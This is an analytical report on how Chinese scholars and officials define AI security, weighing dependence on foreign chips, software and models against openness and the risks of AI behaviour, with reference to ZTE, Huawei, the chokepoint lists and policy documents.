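# Chokepoint technologies and self-reliance in Chinese thinking on AI security

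## What "AI security" and "chokepoint" mean in Chinese debate

China builds its artificial intelligence partly on foreign technology: processors designed in the United States, Dutch machines and American software for making chips, and the free programming libraries in which most developers train their models. Since 2018 the US government has cut several Chinese companies off from some of this technology. Many Chinese security scholars therefore treat dependence on foreign suppliers as an AI security problem, and often rank it first. Other Chinese writers argue that open exchange protects the country better than self-sufficiency, that the behaviour of AI systems is the more serious danger, or that one policy should address both dangers.

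Part of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", which in English usually means that a system does no harm, and "security", which usually means protection against hostile actors. Since 2018 the party leadership has asked for AI that is 安全、可靠、可控 (*anquan, kekao, kekong*). DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy, first translated this as "secure, reliable, and controllable". In its *Forum* on a 2025 speech by Xi Jinping, other specialists used "safe, reliable, and controllable". The editor, Graham Webster, noted that the best translation depends on context and is rarely perfect.

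Chinese officials have classified a shortage of chips as a problem of *anquan*, a word translated as both "safety" and "security", although in ordinary English it would not be called a safety problem. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, used "safety" in the title of its own English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). Among the risks that come from AI systems themselves, the framework lists the chance that "certain countries may use unilateral coercive measures", such as export restrictions, and interrupt the supply of chips, software and tools. China's internet regulator released a second version in September 2025, and English-language reports translated its name differently. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) uses "Safety" in the framework's title but "AI security" when describing its aims,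 while CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* (2025) uses "security" in the framework's name.

*Anquan* also covers political risks. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville examined standards that require developers to test their models against 31 kinds of *anquan* risk. Breaches of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, head the list. Colville warns Western readers not to assume that a Chinese pledge on "AI safety" means what they would mean by it. The warning is fair, but Chinese standards cover other risks too. A short earlier standard for generative AI, translated by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, includes all the senses of *anquan* that matter here. It addresses algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, gives guidelines for answering questions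 about Chinese history, and requires a supply-chain assessment of the hardware the model runs on.

### The doctrine behind the word

In 2014 Xi introduced the Comprehensive National Security Concept (总体国家安全观), also translated as the "total national security paradigm". He told officials to attend to non-traditional threats as well as military ones, and listed political, military, economic, cultural, social, technological, informational, ecological, resource and nuclear security. That list easily covers both a foreign supplier's power to stop chip shipments and an AI system that behaves dangerously.

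The Office of the Central National Security Commission explains how the doctrine applies to technology in *Safeguard Technological Security* (2022), a section of a study guide for Party officials. Most of the section concerns dependence. The Office says that key technologies "cannot be bargained, bought, or begged for", and it directs effort at high-end chips, industrial software, oil and gas, crop seeds and scientific instruments. It adds only near the end that technology "can also become a source of risk", and calls for early-warning systems and faster legislation in several fields, AI first among them. Official doctrine therefore included both dangers before the boom in generative AI.

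### Chokepoint, independent and controllable, indigenous innovation

The Chinese term for chokepoint, *qia bozi* (卡脖子), describes a hand around someone's neck, and some translators prefer "stranglehold" or "bottleneck". In careful use, it means a technology that China needs, cannot yet replace, and could lose if a foreign state or company withheld it. Foreign technology that doesn't meet all three conditions is not a chokepoint in this sense.

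The term "chokepoint" is often used less carefully. The Asymmetric, a newsletter on technology and industry, gives the example of ballpoint pens. China imported the tiny steel balls in pen tips, and in 2011 its science ministry launched a national project to make them at home. The state-owned steelmaker TISCO succeeded after five years and 60 million yuan of public money. Pen manufacturers were reluctant to buy the new balls because they did not work well with the manufacturers' Swiss machine tools or their Japanese and German ink. China still reportedly imports 80 percent of its supply. Nobody had threatened to withhold pen tips, so the state had spent its money on replacing an import that carried little danger. Lin Xueping, a Chinese industry expert quoted in the newsletter, argues that a product listed as a chokepoint is only the visible part of a problem that involves many connected suppliers,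 and that replacing one part may leave China just as dependent.

A technology meets the official standard of "independent and controllable" (自主可控, *zizhu kekong*) if China can make, maintain and change it without foreign permission. Webster interprets "independent" as free from "problematic foreign dependencies or interference", which allows for imports that nobody could use against China.

The third term, "indigenous innovation" (自主创新, *zizhu chuangxin*), describes a way of getting there by developing key technologies at home instead of buying or licensing them. Since the government made it a national goal in a plan for 2006 to 2020, people have disagreed about how much foreign help it permits. *Measuring China's Technological Self-Reliance Drive* (Ding 2023) distinguishes a narrow reading, which aims at fewer foreign suppliers, from a broad one, which also counts adapting imported technology.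 Liu Xielin, a leading Chinese scholar of technology policy, favored the broad reading in 2010: "We don't say that 'indigenous' means developed by China alone." Even a company's nationality can be unclear. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, had an American citizen as its founder, mostly Taiwanese engineers in charge and venture capital from Silicon Valley. Ding concludes that analysts can use the same self-sufficiency figures to support very different accounts.

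Innovation at home does not guarantee control. Huawei designed an AI chip for phones in 2017 and one for servers in 2018, and both were indigenous innovation by any definition. But the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured them, and US restrictions that began in 2019 ended that arrangement.

Control does not guarantee safety either. A model that Chinese engineers trained on Chinese chips can still leak personal data or give dangerous instructions, which is why the generative AI standard has separate tests for a model's output and the origin of its hardware. The vocabulary blurs this distinction because *kekong*, "controllable", appears in both official phrases, and a writer can switch between its two meanings while using the same word. In "independent and controllable" it refers to China's control of the technology, while in "safe, reliable and controllable" it more naturally refers to people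 keeping control of the AI system.

### From ZTE to the Politburo, 2018 to 2025

The present alarm dates from April 2018. On 15 April, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security barred ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, from American goods, software and technology for seven years. ZTE had admitted 380 violations of US export rules, including supplying American equipment to Iran, and had then made false statements about disciplining the employees involved. These reasons, set out in the bureau's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, had nothing to do with AI. ZTE argued in its defence that it would never knowingly have risked a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company".

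American firms supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products, according to JD Supra's *BIS Activates Export Denial*. Losing this minority of parts was enough to threaten the whole business, so the percentage of imports in a product is a poor measure of how exposed its maker is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) lifted the ban within three months, on 13 July, after ZTE had paid $1 billion and placed another $400 million in escrow. Washington had punished ZTE for breaking the law and lying about it, but Beijing was worried that one office in a foreign capital could impose such a penalty at all. The restrictions on Huawei a year later deepened that worry.

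In 2018, *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper under China's science ministry, ran a series on 35 technologies that the country had to import. The series named the foreign suppliers and speculated about what would happen if they stopped selling. CSET, which studied the series, notes that this was unusual, because Chinese policy documents often complain that "others" control key technologies but rarely say which technologies or who controls them.

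Most of the 35 entries concern things like aircraft parts, special steels, bearings and engines. Six are relevant to computing in general, and therefore to AI. The figures below come from *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2020), a summary that the PRC Ministry of Education put on its website. The nanometre figures describe how finely a machine or factory can work, and smaller numbers are better.

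| Technology | Its part in AI | What the newspaper reported in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Photolithography machines | Print the circuits on chips | Best Chinese machine at 90 nanometres; foreign ones at a dozen or so |
| Chips | Run every AI system | Mass production at 28 nanometres in China, 10 abroad |
| Chip design software | Engineers lay out chips with it | Three foreign firms took 70 percent of world revenue |
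| Photoresists | Light-sensitive coatings for lithography | Imports, mainly Japanese, met almost all demand for display panels |
| Operating systems | Run the devices that carry AI applications | Three US companies dominated phones and personal computers |
| Database systems | Store and retrieve data | A few US companies held most of the market |

Laser sensors for self-driving cars and touch sensors for robots are less closely connected to AI. The entry for "core algorithms" covers the software that controls the joints of industrial robots, rather than AI. No entry covers machine-learning software or AI models, which few people in 2018 thought foreigners might withhold.

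The series also suggests that China's dependence on foreign technology had some domestic causes. By CSET's account, many Chinese companies chose foreign components because they doubted the quality of domestic ones, and inventions from Chinese universities often failed to reach the market.

Xi took up the theme in a speech to scientists on 11 September 2020. In *Translation*, DigiChina's version of the speech, Xi (2020) said that "some critical and core technologies are subject to control by others". He traced many bottlenecks to weak basic research at home and asked for more money and freedom for it. He also said that the more other countries try to blockade China, the more important it is for China not to close itself off. The speech does not mention AI, and Xi's examples were seeds, oil, industrial components and medical equipment.

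On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the group of about two dozen leaders at the top of the party, held a study session on AI, its first on the subject since 2018. The official readout, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is a summary of Xi's remarks, not a transcript. According to the readout, Xi told the country to concentrate on "mastering core technologies such as high-end microchips and foundational software" and to build an "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) system of AI hardware and software. In a passage three paragraphs later on "unprecedented risks and challenges", he asked for laws, ethical rules, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI".

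Specialists writing for DigiChina weighed the two passages differently. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read the first as a direct response to US technology controls. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the second Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, agreed that a whole paragraph on risk was unusual for such a document, but judged that it gave existing policy more emphasis without changing its direction. They also noted that Xi named no particular AI risk. Because he did name the technologies he wanted China to master, officials can act on the self-reliance passage more easily.

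### The layers of an AI system

Analysts describe the hardware and software that Xi had in mind as a stack, in which each layer depends on the one below. Chips are at the bottom and do the calculations. Above them are frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build and train models. PyTorch and TensorFlow began at US companies, while Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore are Chinese. The next layer is models, including foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems that other products build on. Some are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run the trained model. Applications such as chatbots are at the top. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, published by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, finds that Beijing would like self-sufficiency in every layer but spreads its support unevenly: chips get the most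 state money, large technology companies carry the work on frameworks, and model developers get a favourable environment with less direct aid. Foreign governments can withhold chips more easily than frameworks, because they can stop shipments at the border but cannot take back software that Chinese developers have already copied.

### Who writes on the subject

Several kinds of institution take part in the debate. The National University of Defense Technology is one of the military universities involved, and Zhu Qichao, who works there, ties AI security to control over the technology. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is the think tank of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Party schools train officials and publish journals for them. The Chinese Academy of Engineering brings together senior engineers and advises the government.

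Many of the other participants work at university centres, especially those at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chokepoint Consortium* profiles Chen, a Tsinghua professor who sits on a committee of the engineering academy, advises officials and companies, and writes about chokepoints for the party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*. On AI risk, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) identifies three people as central to creating the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes: Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. People who hold this many posts are hard to classify by employer, and an institution's name is a weak guide to its members' views.

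Published work seldom opposes the leadership's line openly, and authors rarely need to, because the line supports several different positions. Those who want domestic chips above all can quote the study guide on technologies that money cannot buy. Those who fear isolation can quote the same chapter, where the Office of the Central National Security Commission insists that independent innovation "must not be carried out behind closed doors". Those who worry about the technology itself can quote the passage on technology as a source of risk. Their differences show in which of these passages they put first, how many pages they give it, and which of the others they mention only briefly near the end.

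## The case that AI security means control over the technology

The Party study guide's line about technologies that money cannot buy is a conclusion. Chinese security scholars have supplied reasons for it, though seldom all in one place. Put together from several of their texts, and at its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI is becoming a basis of national power, both economic and military.
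2. A few foreign companies, answering to a few foreign governments, supply the inputs that advanced AI needs.
3. Those governments have already cut Chinese buyers off from some of these inputs.
4. A state that others can cut off from AI cannot guarantee its other kinds of security, because they increasingly rely on AI.
5. Control over the inputs therefore comes first.

This report calls this position the control view. It depends on empirical questions about whether AI adds to national power, who supplies its inputs, what governments have withheld and how much harm a cut-off would do. Putting control first, however, is a judgement about priorities. Someone could accept every factual claim on the list and still think that a badly behaved AI system threatens China sooner than an embargo does. The word "guarantee" also sets a very high standard, since few states can guarantee their supply of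 oil or medicines and most settle for a tolerable risk.

### Whether a lead in AI feeds on itself

Much of the urgency comes from a fear that latecomers will never catch up. *A Reshaped World*, an article on ChatGPT and national security by scholars at Huaqiao University, argues that early leaders pull further ahead because large models need sustained investment in training and infrastructure. A breakthrough in algorithms or computing power then spills over into other technologies, and latecomers end up following the leader's methods and rules. The scholars call this "winner takes all". They think countries under chip restrictions will find it especially hard to "overtake on the curve", a Chinese phrase for using a moment of change to pass the leader. Poorer countries can either learn from the leaders and become more dependent on them, or accept the industries that the leaders no longer want.

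Only part of this has come true. In *“主权人工智能”在“全球南方”的兴起及中国的合作应对*, a study of "sovereign AI" in developing countries, Fudan University scholars Zhang and Chen (2026) cite Stanford figures that rank China first in the world for AI patents and papers and second to the United States for top models. China reached that position under chip restrictions, so the leader's advantage has compounded more slowly than the Huaqiao scholars feared. But China still trails in top models, and Zhang and Chen add that Chinese chips cannot yet fully replace foreign ones for the heaviest training work.

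Their figures on concentration also differ between models and chips. American companies made two thirds of the leading language models, while Nvidia held about 95 percent of the market for advanced training chips, an estimate that goes back to a 2024 news report. The claim that a few foreign suppliers control the inputs is therefore much stronger for chips than for models, where China is one of the main producers.

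Zhu Qichao, who directs a strategy think tank at the National University of Defense Technology, makes the fullest case about military power in *AI Empowerment of National Security* (2025). Most of the article's evidence is American, including Palantir's software for combining intelligence from many sources and US Army exercises in which four AI systems cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from hours to under a minute. Zhu concludes from such cases that AI widens the gap between strong and weak states, and that technological dependence may make states that lag behind more vulnerable. Exercises take place in prepared conditions, so they are weaker evidence of what a system can do than a war would give. Zhu's use of them is still good evidence of what Chinese planners worry about.

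### What foreign governments have withheld

American restrictions are the best-documented part of the argument. *中美科技博弈背景下我国现代化产业体系建设* (Cai and Zhang, 2026), a study of Chinese industry under US pressure, groups them by presidency. Under Barack Obama the two countries still opened a joint clean energy research centre, but in 2016 Obama blocked a Chinese company from buying Aixtron, a German semiconductor firm with an American branch. Donald Trump's first administration tightened export controls, screened Chinese investment more strictly and limited visas for Chinese students and researchers in technical fields. Joe Biden's administration stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies and worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking equipment. By January 2024 the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods,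 included more than 800 Chinese companies, institutions and individuals.

Cai and Zhang see a more flexible form of containment in Trump's second term. Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a mid-range AI chip, and paused additions to the Entity List to obtain Chinese rare earths. These concessions show that China can withhold supplies too, which weakens the idea that it can only wait to be cut off.

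Some of the other evidence Chinese writers offer is weaker. In *人工智能治理中的技术自主权*, an article on the right to technological autonomy, Zhao (2025) states that the United States shut down Iraq's internet during the Iraq war through the root servers, the machines at the top of the internet's address system. Zhao gives no source. The argument does not depend on this claim, because the ban on ZTE and the later restrictions on Huawei are public record.

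*Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues, 2025) examines whether those restrictions produced the control view or confirmed what Beijing already believed. It starts from China's turn towards self-reliance after about three decades of joining global research and supply networks. Realist theories of international relations would predict suspicion of foreign technology all along, and liberal theories would predict continued openness, so neither explains the change.

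Tan and colleagues attribute it to "knowledge shocks", unexpected events that seem to reveal something new about the risks or gains of depending on others. In their account, Chinese agencies have different priorities, so a ministry responsible for growth may see the same foreign supplier differently from one responsible for security. A shock gives leaders a common point around which to align these agencies.

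To test this, the researchers used computer analysis to trace how language changed across more than half a million articles on science and technology, published in over 650 Chinese newspapers between 2005 and 2021. They then examined policy documents and leaders' speeches from the same years to see whether institutions had changed too. They found a shift after two shocks, Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 about American electronic surveillance and the US campaign to isolate Chinese technology companies, which began in 2018. Policy had previously combined home-grown technology with continued dependence on foreign partners, but it came to emphasise security, resilience and central control.

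The study makes the link plausible but does not prove it. Its text analysis is descriptive, so it can show that the language changed around an event but cannot rule out other causes from the same period. Xi Jinping became party leader in November 2012, only months before Snowden's disclosures, and the change of leader could also have changed the newspapers' language. Tan and colleagues use the press as a record of official discourse, which suits a study of how a state coordinates itself but is little evidence of what scholars privately thought. The articles cover all of science and technology, not just AI, and the collection ends before ChatGPT and the chip controls of October 2022. The researchers acknowledge that one country's history cannot establish how states in general behave.

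The two shocks also raised different worries. Snowden described surveillance through technology that people were free to buy and use, so the worry was what that technology might be doing. The restrictions on ZTE and Huawei stopped deliveries of technology that worked well, which raised doubts about future supply. "Independent and controllable" became the official answer to both worries, which helps explain why writers move so easily between them.

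### How much a cut-off would hurt

Losing access to AI endangers other kinds of security only if a country uses AI widely. Zhang and Chen expect wide use because they regard AI as a general-purpose technology, one that changes most of the economy as electricity did. The effects they discuss involve weapons and intelligence, the organisation of industry, fraud and cyberattacks, and the cultural slant of a model's answers. Zhu adds the protection of critical infrastructure, where AI systems can detect attacks and predict how a failure will spread. But Zhu notes that, paradoxically, the more an operator relies on these systems for protection, the more it is exposed to their faults, and nobody fully understands how they work.

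How quickly a cut-off would do harm depends on the technology. A company that rents a foreign model over the internet could lose it at once. A country denied new chips keeps the ones it has and falls behind gradually as they age. Software that developers have already downloaded keeps working, although they may lose later updates. Zhang and Chen note that more and more models run on remote servers, often in another country, where the danger of sudden loss is greatest. China is less exposed to this danger than most countries because Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies offer their own large models. The chip restrictions work more slowly, leaving more time to respond, but may do more damage in the end.

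### Domestic chips and much else

Zhu's programme for self-reliance goes beyond chips and includes much of what other authors would call technical safety. The first of its four recommendations is an "independent and controllable" ecosystem with three levels. At the bottom, China should overcome its chokepoints in chip manufacturing and frameworks. In the middle, it should develop explainable algorithms that resist interference, so that systems that advise decision-makers are reliable. At the top, it should combine AI with other information technology in security applications.

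Zhu warns that deep neural networks may hide systematic bias, that groups of interacting AI systems may behave unpredictably, and that federated learning, a method of training one model on data held in separate places, may leak information about that data. Zhu's remedies are explainable AI and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Zhu wants reliable systems mainly because the state's security services will use them. The other three recommendations, which have lower priority, are to find more uses for AI in national security, to set up flexible regulation with audits and ethical review, and to cooperate abroad through the United Nations, groups such as BRICS, and talks with the United States and Europe.

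In *Challenge and Response of the Large Language Model to National Security* (2024), Mo Hongwei of Harbin Engineering University argues that large language models threaten data security, cultural security and social stability, and calls for an independent and controllable "innovation ecosystem" planned at national level. Self-reliance addresses some of these dangers better than others. When Chinese users type sensitive information into a domestic chatbot rather than a foreign one, it stays in the country. A model trained mostly on foreign text may carry foreign political assumptions, and a Chinese developer can choose different text. But a Chinese model can produce a convincing rumour or a fraudulent message as easily as an American one, so the model's origin makes little difference to harms of that sort.

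The Huaqiao scholars seem to have seen this difficulty, because their remedies go well beyond supply. At home, they want a national AI committee to end the overlap between agencies, more support for basic research, and shared databases and computing power. They also want China to take "a more open and inclusive attitude" to recruiting foreign-trained researchers. They put the country's shortage of relevant talent at nearly 30 million people, which can hardly mean researchers alone. Abroad, they want China to share its technology with developing countries, partly to win friends and partly to break up an American-led technology alliance. *A Reshaped World* also proposes legal measures under which companies would file information about their training data, a government team would review what models generate, and the results would affect a company's credit rating and tax treatment. Designers,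 users and maintainers would share legal liability when something goes wrong.

In the same article, the scholars also fear that large technology companies could "hijack" state power, because the companies hold the data, the algorithms and the expertise. Their examples are Google and Microsoft, but the reasoning applies to Chinese companies too. This fear fits poorly with the control view, because moving production to China gives the Chinese government more legal power over the producer without helping officials understand what the producer has built.

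### A right to autonomy, and whose

Zhao, who teaches law at Beihang University, tries to turn the case for control into a legal claim. China already asserts cyber sovereignty, the right of a state to govern the internet within its borders. Zhao argues that because the internet runs on technology, this right extends to the development of that technology, including AI. Under the resulting "right to technological autonomy", a state may manage its own innovation, choose its own foreign partners, and answer outside attacks on its innovation with countermeasures of the same degree. The limit on countermeasures is meant to keep states from expanding the right indefinitely. Zhao also confines the right to information technology, so it would not cover medical biotechnology, for instance.

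Zhao admits that the hardest problem is deciding which acts violate the right, and suggests judging them by their threat to network security and their effect on a country's ability to innovate. A deeper problem is that if every state may choose its own partners, the United States may presumably choose not to sell chips to China. Zhao's best answer is that Washington also presses chip companies to take sides and draws other countries into its camp. That is a fair complaint about pressure on a Dutch company, but a weaker one about an American company's exports, which the American government controls under the same kind of sovereignty that Zhao defends.

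Zhang and Chen avoid part of this problem by setting a less demanding goal. They distinguish "AI sovereignty", a state's right to govern AI, from "sovereign AI", its practical ability to do so. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, did much to popularise the second term, which he promoted in Dubai in 2024, and Zhang and Chen point out that it helps Nvidia sell chips. They use it to mean control of the technology, whether or not the country owns it. Data, models, money and researchers all cross borders, they argue, so a country should import what it needs while keeping the power to decide how it is used. They call this open strategic autonomy.

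Zhang and Chen also give an unusual reason for state authority. The German jurist Carl Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides in an emergency, when ordinary rules fail. Zhang and Chen argue that AI makes such emergencies more likely, because it changes faster than legislation and because even a model's designers cannot fully predict or explain it. Unsafe behaviour is therefore one of their reasons for state control. Their argument supports letting some public authority intervene, but it offers much less guidance on what that authority should do once it controls a system that its own designers do not fully understand.

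Indonesia, one of their two case studies, fits the argument less well. Huawei has upgraded an Indonesian telephone network, the payments arm of the technology group GoTo has moved to Alibaba's data centre in Jakarta, and Tencent has promised to invest $500 million by 2030. Zhang and Chen treat this as autonomy because Indonesia keeps its data at home and gains skills. But an Indonesian official who accepted the five steps of the control view would see that the Chinese government could order these companies to stop serving Indonesia. Zhang and Chen reply, in effect, that China does not use technology to dominate others, whereas the United States does. The argument is then about the supplier's intentions, which can change, and no longer about dependence itself. Tan and colleagues cite China's export controls on rare earths as an example of how a state can use even raw materials for coercion.

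*Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Li, 2024), by Li Yan of CICIR, separates two tasks. The first is to work out why and how AI affects national security, which Li calls the "sense of security" problem. The second is "securitization". Western scholars generally use that word for the process by which leaders persuade others to treat an issue as an existential threat. Li uses it in a more practical sense, to mean designing and managing the work of protection and, above all, building the capacity to do it. Li finds that practice has moved ahead of theory here. The framework is useful because it leaves open which capacity a country lacks, so a shortage of either advanced chips or people who can test a model would count.

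### Choosing which technologies to control

A state that puts control first still has to decide which technologies to control. In 2018, the science ministry's newspaper listed 35 candidates chosen by journalists. In April 2019, according to the Jamestown Foundation, the National Natural Science Foundation of China used its emergency programme to commission a more systematic study. Six lead scholars directed dozens of researchers for a year. The grants were small, at 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) for the main project and 160,000 yuan for each of the smaller ones. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List less than a month after the call for applications.

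In a 2020 paper, Chen Jin, the Tsinghua professor who led the main project, and a co-author proposed a mostly organisational solution. Government bodies and outside participants would help determine which technologies are chokepoints, and a high-level authority would then coordinate the work on them. An early-warning system would look for the next ones. They judged China's existing arrangements inadequate because departments coordinated badly. In 2023 the party created a Central Commission for Science and Technology, much as Chen Jin had recommended, though Jamestown thinks officials were probably already considering similar ideas.

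Another of the six, Zhang Zhihe of Shaanxi Normal University, proposed a method for identifying chokepoint technologies. It combines data on patents, which show who owns the important inventions in a field, with the Delphi method, a structured way of questioning experts. Patents do not cover know-how that companies keep secret, and they cannot show whether a foreign government would ever stop a sale. Experts have some reason to rate their own field as critical, particularly when funding may follow. As Jamestown describes them, neither Zhang's method nor Chen Jin's system includes a formula for ranking chokepoints. In Chen's system, senior officials decide the ranking.

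Counts of chokepoint technologies need similar care. Cai and Zhang repeat a 2021 estimate that China has more than 600 of them in medicine, communications, electric vehicles and other new industries. More than 400 count as completely dependent on foreign supply, meaning that domestic products meet less than 20 percent of the need. Nearly 200 more count as seriously dependent, with domestic products meeting 20 to 40 percent. These thresholds measure reliance on imports, not whether China could find another supplier or whether anyone is likely to cut it off. Using import share to set funding priorities could therefore direct money to harmless dependencies, such as the steel balls in pens, and miss dangerous ones, such as ZTE's American parts.

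Cai and Zhang are more helpful on causes. They name five:

- Foreign governments restrict key components, and domestic replacements take a long time to develop and to prove themselves with customers.
- China has few sources for advanced technology and little say over international standards. EU members run over half the technical secretariats at the two main standards bodies, while China runs about 12 percent at one and 5 percent at the other.
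- Basic research is weak, and too few inventions become products.
- Universities reward the number of papers published more than original work.
- Companies cannot carry the cost and risk of such research alone.

Foreign restrictions are one of several causes, and the last three are domestic. Money alone has not removed them, although Chinese spending on research and development rose from about 129 billion yuan in 2002 to 3.6 trillion in 2024. Basic research received roughly 7 percent of the 2024 total. Cai and Zhang mostly blame the gap between university science and industrial use. Among other remedies, they propose closer cooperation between universities and industry and a different way of evaluating academics.

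Dependence on foreign technology also seems to perpetuate itself. As long as Chinese chipmakers could buy foreign lithography machines, work on domestic ones stagnated. When the United States cut Huawei off from advanced chips in 2020, Huawei turned to SMIC, which gained a large customer and a reason to improve. On this account, the embargo helped Chinese suppliers more than years of official encouragement had. This supports the claim that self-reliance is possible, but it also implies that Chinese companies will keep preferring foreign products whenever they can get them, unless the state makes them buy domestic ones.

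### Control of supply and control of behaviour

The main objection to the control view is that a model built entirely on Chinese technology can still be unsafe. Control over supply determines who can make, sell or switch off a system, but how the system behaves depends on how it is trained, tested and used. The objection is serious because the control view's own supporters report the facts behind it. Zhu describes systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and Zhang and Chen say that even the people who design them can't.

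The reply is that a state cannot inspect or repair AI it does not control. Zhao argues in general terms that keeping risk within bounds depends on an independent ability to develop AI. In practice, inspectors need access to a model's parameters and perhaps to records of its training. Repairing a model takes engineers, computing power and permission to change it. A foreign supplier could refuse all of these, or could stop sending updates during a political dispute, when they were most needed. A regulator also has little bargaining power if the country has no alternative. It may have to tolerate a foreign system it finds unsafe because hospitals or banks cannot do without it.

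This is a good argument for having some independent capacity, and especially for having alternatives, but a weaker one for making everything at home. Inspecting a technology requires access to it, but does not always require producing it. Chinese engineers can download a foreign open-weight model, test it and retrain it without anyone's permission. Zhang and Chen rely on this point when they recommend Chinese open models to other countries, because openness lets the importer check a model against its own values and rules. Domestic production does not guarantee inspection either, since a Chinese company can keep its model closed to outsiders. If it did, the Huaqiao scholars would have had little reason to propose compulsory filing and review.

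Chips are a better case for the reply. A finished processor is very hard to check for hidden functions, so control over its design and manufacture gives an assurance that later inspection cannot. Chips also limit repair, because retraining a large model and testing it thoroughly both take a great deal of computing power. A country that cannot obtain enough processors will find it harder to do safety work of any kind. More processors make that work possible, but somebody still has to decide to use them for testing when new products compete for the same machines. Cai Cuihong, another Chinese scholar of technology and security, has also warned that hasty replacement can add risk if the domestic product is less reliable than the import.

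Control and safe behaviour are partly connected. Control of chips helps with both supply and safety, and access to a model's parameters helps with safety regardless of who made the model. Explaining a model's decisions is a separate research problem, and Zhu treats it as one that needs its own effort alongside chip manufacturing. To show that control should come before that research, a writer would have to compare how likely and how harmful a cutoff would be with how likely and how harmful an AI failure would be. Zhu, Zhao, and Zhang and Chen describe both dangers at length but do not make this comparison.

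## The case for openness and mutual dependence

Some Chinese scholars think that exchange with other countries protects China better than self-sufficiency would. Proponents of this openness view argue that building every layer of the AI stack alone is slow and wastes money, and that isolation would widen the gap with the leaders because China may lose touch with the foreign companies and researchers it was learning from. They also expect foreign governments to hesitate to hurt China as long as their own companies need Chinese goods, customers or technology.

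Few of these scholars recommend openness alone. *Mind the Gap*, a review of mainland journal articles on "decoupling", the separation of the Chinese and American economies, found that authors often advised China to keep opening up while becoming more self-reliant. Qin and Jiang (2023), in *拜登政府对华技术地缘政治竞争*, want technology policy to give equal weight to self-strengthening and openness. *U.S. Technology Competition with China and China's Countermeasures*, by two Chinese economists, similarly recommends better relations with America's allies, more trade with developing countries, continued talks with Washington and more investment in science at home. These scholars disagree with the control view mostly about what to do when openness and self-reliance conflict, for instance when a Chinese product costs more and works less well than the import it replaces.

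### Who loses from a separation

In early 2022, researchers at Peking University concluded that a technological separation would hurt both China and the United States, but would probably hurt China more, according to the South China Morning Post's *Top Chinese university pulls report*. The team, led by Wang Jisi, a veteran specialist on the United States, compared the two countries in information technology, AI and aerospace. The university's Institute of International and Strategic Studies published the report on 30 January, according to Asia Times. *Beijing will come out of decoupling worse off than the US*, also in the South China Morning Post, quotes the researchers' expectation that the industries still linked would be those that are "low-tech or have low added value". They also thought that an alliance of technologically advanced democracies could isolate China, and that China would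 struggle to bring back talent that had gone to the United States to study.

The institute took the report down in less than a day, though an eight-page summary survived. The China Project's *Why did a Peking University paper on China’s tech deficiencies get deleted?* presumes that people in authority found the report too negative. If that plausible guess is right, the limits on what could be published had tightened since 2018, when the science ministry's newspaper could print a list of 35 technologies that China had to import.

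If China would lose more from a separation, it has equally strong reasons to avoid one and to prepare for one, so advocates of openness and of self-reliance can both cite the finding. Which reason matters more depends on whether China has any choice about separating. Most of the scholars in *Mind the Gap* believed that the United States was driving the separation, in which case Chinese openness can soften it but not prevent it.

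Yang, Zhang and Li (2024), in *大国博弈背景下人工智能对全球产业链安全的影响与治理*, focus on how self-reliance harms the world as a whole, rather than China in particular. They write that a few rich countries hold most of the world's computing power, and that others, fearing they will lose access to it, begin to build their own systems. They grant that this makes each country's supply safer, but argue that when many countries do it at once, they duplicate facilities, build more capacity than they need, and adopt incompatible technical standards.

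The reasoning is stronger than the numbers given with it. Yang and colleagues put China's yearly shortage at about 120 million servers, several times what the whole world buys in a year. They also attribute a 20 percent fall in production efficiency to limits on data flows, although it is hard to see how anyone could isolate that effect across the global economy.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose sharing computing power through an international platform, giving developing countries loans and donated equipment, setting common rules for moving data across borders, and creating a tribunal for data disputes and a United Nations committee on algorithms. But the United States has the most advanced chips and so the least reason to share them, and Yang and colleagues themselves describe it restricting exports to preserve its lead. China and developing countries could set up the computing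 platform without the United States, but it would have few of the chips that China most lacks.

### Whether pressure makes China stronger

Supporters of self-reliance can reply that foreign pressure speeds up progress. Even Su and Jia (2025), who favour openness, write in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* that past blockades led the targeted country to replace imports faster and become independent.

Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies, is more cautious. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (12 August 2026), an interviewer asked her whether new American restrictions might strengthen Chinese AI. She answered that pressure can force progress, but the effect "is not automatic". She expects costs to rise in the short term and companies to gain a reason to develop substitutes in the medium term. In the long term, she thinks the whole technology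 ecosystem may take a new shape, and a leap in capability might come only after this process.

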